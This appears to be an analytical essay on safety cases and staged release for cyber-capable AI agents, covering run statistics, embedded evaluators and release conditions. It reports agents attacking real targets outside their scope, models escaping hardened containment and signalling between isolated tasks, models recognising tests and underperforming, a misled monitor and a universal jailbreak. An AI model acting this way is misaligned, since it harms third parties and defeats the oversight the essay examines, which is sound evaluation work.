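The weak point is that the safeguards tested are often not the ones released. After AISI found its universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, OpenAI changed the model's safeguards, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix, which may well be true, but the public had no way to verify it.

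**The agent stays within scope.** Decoy targets and simulated temptations provide most of the evidence. Astra's results on them show how much an agent's behavior depends on the setting, which the developer doesn't control after release. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component* argues that a Google DeepMind safety case, presented as an inability argument, actually depended on oversight around the model, which a customer who buys the model doesn't get. The paper recommends that developers supply a safety justification with the model and state the conditions under which it applies, as manufacturers of railway and car parts do. For a cyber-capable agent, those conditions might be a written list of permitted targets, a monitor that can stop the agent, and no passwords for systems outside the test.

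**The added risk is small.** Anthropic argued this in June, when it said weaker models could find the same flaws as Fable 5. To make this argument about a whole model, a developer has to estimate how much harm attackers would do with and without the model. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) attempts this for several kinds of attack. It estimates expected yearly losses when attackers have unrestricted access to the best AI of the time, and when they have an AI that gets the top score on every indicator in the risk model.

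That work assumes an attack succeeds only if every stage does, so small improvements in skill can greatly raise the chance of success. An attacker with a 90% chance at each of ten stages succeeds about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), which rises to about 90% if the chance at each stage is 99%. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) uses the same kind of model, a network of linked probabilities, to make a threshold stated in words measurable. In its phishing example, the increase in attack volume can take four values, and their probabilities may depend on what tools are available and how well defenders detect phishing.

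Company frameworks could use such models to put a number on words like "significant". The numbers would be rough, though, because the estimates of what AI adds come partly from benchmarks such as Cybench, some of whose answers are online. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues chose to state their threshold in words because a number would have implied a precision that nobody had.

A bigger problem is that the baseline rises with every release. If each new model adds 10% to the risk from the tools already available, ten releases multiply the risk by 2.6 (1.1¹⁰), yet each developer can truthfully say that it added little. Comparing a model with existing tools also doesn't justify unauthorised action by the agent itself. If an agent breaks into a stranger's server, it's no defence that criminals could have done the same with another model.

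**People can detect and reverse the harm.** This claim depends on whether the people watching an agent can stop it before it does irreversible harm. OpenAI's alert rules allow about an hour from the first sign of trouble to a stop, which would have been enough at Hugging Face. An hour wouldn't be enough to stop an agent from deleting a database or copying private files, and a leak of private files can't be reversed. Goemans and colleagues also noted that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model. A plan to take a model offline therefore depends on the company's willingness to use it.

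A good safety case would combine the four, but combining them helps less than it seems to if they share a cause of failure. If four protections each failed one time in ten, independently, all of them would fail together once in 10,000 times. But failures may not be independent. The reasoning that convinced Mythos 5 its targets were simulated led it to act outside its scope, and also misled one of the monitors that Anthropic later tried on the incident.

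### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an agent does something forbidden with probability *p* in each run, and the runs don't affect one another. The chance that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A clean record makes a given *p* implausible if that chance is below 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For more than about 30 runs, this is close to 3 divided by *n*.

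| Clean runs | Highest plausible rate | Bad events per million tasks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 259,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

A small trial can easily miss a serious problem. In AISI's July tests, agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%). At that rate, a trial of ten runs would include no such action about 43% of the time (0.918¹⁰), and AISI would have needed 36 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

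The average also hides large differences between models. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of 43 runs, so a set of ten runs would have been clean only about 10% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in 1 of 35, so ten runs would have been clean about 75% of the time. The other five models had no bad runs, but they averaged only about nine runs each. A clean record over nine runs is compatible with a misbehavior rate as high as 28%, which is higher than the rate AISI observed for Mythos 5.

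All of this assumes that the runs are independent, and AISI's weren't, because later agents reused what an earlier one had left online. AISI says the 19 unsanctioned actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity and were not separate incidents. Its 8.2% rate may therefore overstate how often an agent would start such behaviour without help, and is certainly less precise than a rate from 122 independent runs.

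Dependence between runs is most misleading when every run is clean. If 300 clean runs come from 30 groups of ten, and every agent in a group does whatever the first one does, the testers have only 30 independent observations, and the highest plausible failure rate is 9.5%, not 1%. Agents can influence each other through a shared service, a shared account or a public website, and a common setup error can make them all behave alike even without contact. Starting each run on a fresh machine doesn't guarantee independence. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that when the company set its strongest models to attack its own containment, they found ways to communicate between supposedly isolated tasks.

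The calculation also assumes that testers notice every bad event. If a monitor catches only half of them, the highest plausible rate doubles.

Even very rare failures matter because people use these models so much. The four break-ins that Anthropic found in its own records were about one per 120 million transcripts scanned. No developer could establish a rate that low by running realistic attacks on a cyber range. Even showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million runs without a break-in. At $168 each, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, those runs would cost about $500 million. Evidence about rare events therefore has to come from monitored use. This is a good reason to release in stages, since each group of users adds far more runs than the testers could.

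However, cost is a poor reason to use very small samples. At the same price per run, 300 runs would cost about $50,000, which is little for a leading developer, although people would still have to review the results. AISI's 12 runs were enough to show that the model could take over the network, but 12 runs without misbehaviour would be weak evidence of good behaviour, because a misbehaviour rate of up to 22% would still be plausible.

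### Models that recognise a test

Models sometimes recognise that they are in a test, and some can underperform without getting caught, so good behaviour or a low score in a test may not carry over to real use. More runs don't remove this bias, because they only give a more precise estimate of how the model behaves when it suspects a test.

Developers therefore need evidence that depends less on how the model interprets its situation. They can examine what its training rewarded and monitor how it behaves in ordinary work. To look for hidden abilities, they can train it on examples of successfully completed tasks, as Goemans and colleagues suggest, though this can fail if the examples are poor.

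Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview supports the emphasis on real use. The company ran a 24-hour alignment review before letting more of its staff use the model as an agent, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that the main safeguard should move from tests before deployment towards staged deployment, live monitoring and "recurrent authorization", meaning that permission to use a model should lapse unless somebody renews it.

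### Who checks the evidence

Until autumn 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release, sometimes on terms that limited what they could say. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

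In September, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to bring independent evaluators into their companies. Anthropic has since given a team from METR employee-like access, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), and is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines the terms reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It also draws on the announcements of two assessors, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

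| Assessor and host | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models; its November report covered how far AI speeds up the company's research | Six staff; Anthropic cannot veto conclusions but can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports; OpenAI can request redactions; information from employees needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
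| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a planned second assessment covers its monitors | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, without pay; OpenAI can request redactions; no publication about internal-only models |
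| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; also publishes findings |

Sam Altman promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access isn't comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

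Transluce negotiated some useful protections. It will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, and the full report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But if Transluce finds a serious problem during the six weeks in a model that only OpenAI's staff use, like the one involved in the July incidents, the public won't learn of it from Transluce.

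Redaction has already limited what outsiders can check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence missing. When a committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions, Pip White, the head of Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused to provide the full report because the details could help other developers. White (2026) accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

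Cyber evidence would pose the same dilemma, because a complete account of how testers broke a safeguard would help attackers. A sensible compromise is to give that account to a government institute that already handles such material, so that readers at least know someone other than the developer and its chosen assessor has seen it.

Giving outsiders access to inside information is still worthwhile, because it can lead them to disagree in public. METR used non-public material in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. That dispute concerned automated research, but a safety case about cyberattacks also needs an outside reader who is free to disagree publicly.

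None of OpenAI's four assessments covers whether outside users can get a released model to help with an attack. OpenAI says this first phase focuses on training and internal use. Checking the safeguards against misuse is still left to hired firms and government institutes, and developers can decline the institutes' help. Anthropic did so in September, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

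An assessor also has no say in release decisions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims for assessors to try to verify or falsify. It warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings don't affect decisions. The proposal would fit staged release well, because a developer could name in advance the claims that must survive this testing before each move.

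### Conditions for each move

No company or government had adopted a complete set of conditions by early December 2026. The table gives one based on current practice, published proposals and inference from that year's events.

| | Start isolated tests | Move to cyber ranges | Allow restricted live access | General release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim to prove | Practice at AISI: containment does not depend on the model's good behaviour. | Inference: the agent can finish the task inside the range and does not try to leave it. | Inference: users have permission to test their targets, and the agent keeps to those targets. | Practice at OpenAI: safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Inference: the developer says how small that is. |
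| Tests | Practice at OpenAI: its strongest models attack the containment. Inference: they also attack every shared service. | Practice at AISI: staff check that the intended solution works. Inference: at least 300 independent runs with decoy targets. | Practice: identity checks and simulated tests of scope. Inference: supervised trials at organisations that agree to them. | Practice: outside experts attack the safeguards. Proposed by *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component*: a safety justification for customers. |
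| What would refute it | Inference: any route to a real system, or any channel between separate runs. | Inference: one attack on a real system, or more attempts on decoys than a stated limit. | Inference: more out-of-scope actions than a stated limit, or use by people nobody approved. | Inference: a universal jailbreak of the final configuration that gives attackers help they cannot get elsewhere. |
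| Who should judge | Practice: the organisation running the test. Inference: somebody outside the test team who can stop it. | Practice: the organisation running the range. Proposed by Apollo Research: outside assessors who check stated claims. | Practice: the developer, plus the US government for Anthropic's top tier. Inference: an outside assessor who can read session records. | Practice: the developer's leadership. Proposed by OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*: stronger public institutions that evaluate models before deployment. |
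| What sends a model back | Practice at OpenAI: training stops automatically if a model reaches the internet. Inference: it resumes only after a new attack on the containment fails. | Practice at AISI: it paused its riskiest tests in July until it had changed its environment. Inference: the agent returns to offline tasks. | Practice: the developer closes individual accounts. Inference: it suspends the whole tier if the agent itself caused the problem. | Practice: Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 under a government order. Proposed by the Institute for Security and Technology: permission that needs regular renewal. |

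The isolated test needs the strictest proof of containment because it has the fewest other protections. The attackers in that test should be the strongest models available. In OpenAI's October exercise, the company's agents escaped from hardened virtual machines and found new routes to the internet, and OpenAI strengthened its defences before it resumed frontier training. The same containment might have passed if only people or older models had tested it.

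Good isolation doesn't make a test's results valid. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) separates the claim that an environment contains a system from the claim that it produces reliable measurements, which needs its own evidence. A sealed range can still give the agent an impossible task or an accidental head start, as AISI's did at different times. Somebody should check for both problems before a result counts towards a move.

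Before restricted live access begins, the developer should publish a numerical limit on out-of-scope actions, because customers and outsiders can't judge a developer that never states one. Suppose the limit is one minor out-of-scope action per 1,000 sessions, though a developer might defend a different number. About 3,000 sessions without any such action would support the claim that the agent stays within the limit. If the true rate were exactly at the limit, four or more such actions in 1,000 sessions would happen only about 2% of the time, so four would be a reasonable trigger for suspending the tier. One deliberate attack on a stranger's system should also be enough to suspend it.

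Anthropic objects that preset tests go out of date, and the same objection applies to fixed limits. It is a good argument against limits that permit release automatically, but a weaker one against limits that trigger a suspension, because experts can review the case and lift the suspension if the alarm was false. Without a preset limit, the decision to suspend falls to people who have just launched a product and would lose money by withdrawing it.

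Developers tend to leave such details for later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the framework of Magic, a company that builds coding models. Magic promised to describe its protections "in more detail" before deploying a model with frontier coding skills. Until then, outsiders have nothing to hold the company to.

A developer can move a model back a stage without withdrawing it from everyone. A flaw in a classifier might justify blocking exploit requests for ordinary accounts while vetted defenders keep their access. If the agent attacks targets its user never named, every group with live access should lose the ability to run it unsupervised, because the problem doesn't depend on who the user is. If an account is stolen, the developer should close it and check how the thief got in. In each case, the developer should have to repeat the test that failed,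 on the exact version it wants to restore, before widening access again.

A new checkpoint, a new tool, a larger token budget or a new kind of target should also reopen the decision and require new evidence, even when nothing has gone wrong. Mythos Preview's results on Cooling Tower showed why this is necessary for new checkpoints. Repeating every test for every small update would be wasteful, so a developer could reasonably rerun a short set first and run the rest only if the results had shifted.

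None of this works for an open-weight model after release, so Goemans and colleagues wrote that its safety case may need more foresight. Safeguards that users can remove and plans to detect and reverse harm count for almost nothing. The developer has to show that the model can't do serious damage, or that it adds little to what attackers already have, and the evidence has to account for tools and training methods that appear after release.
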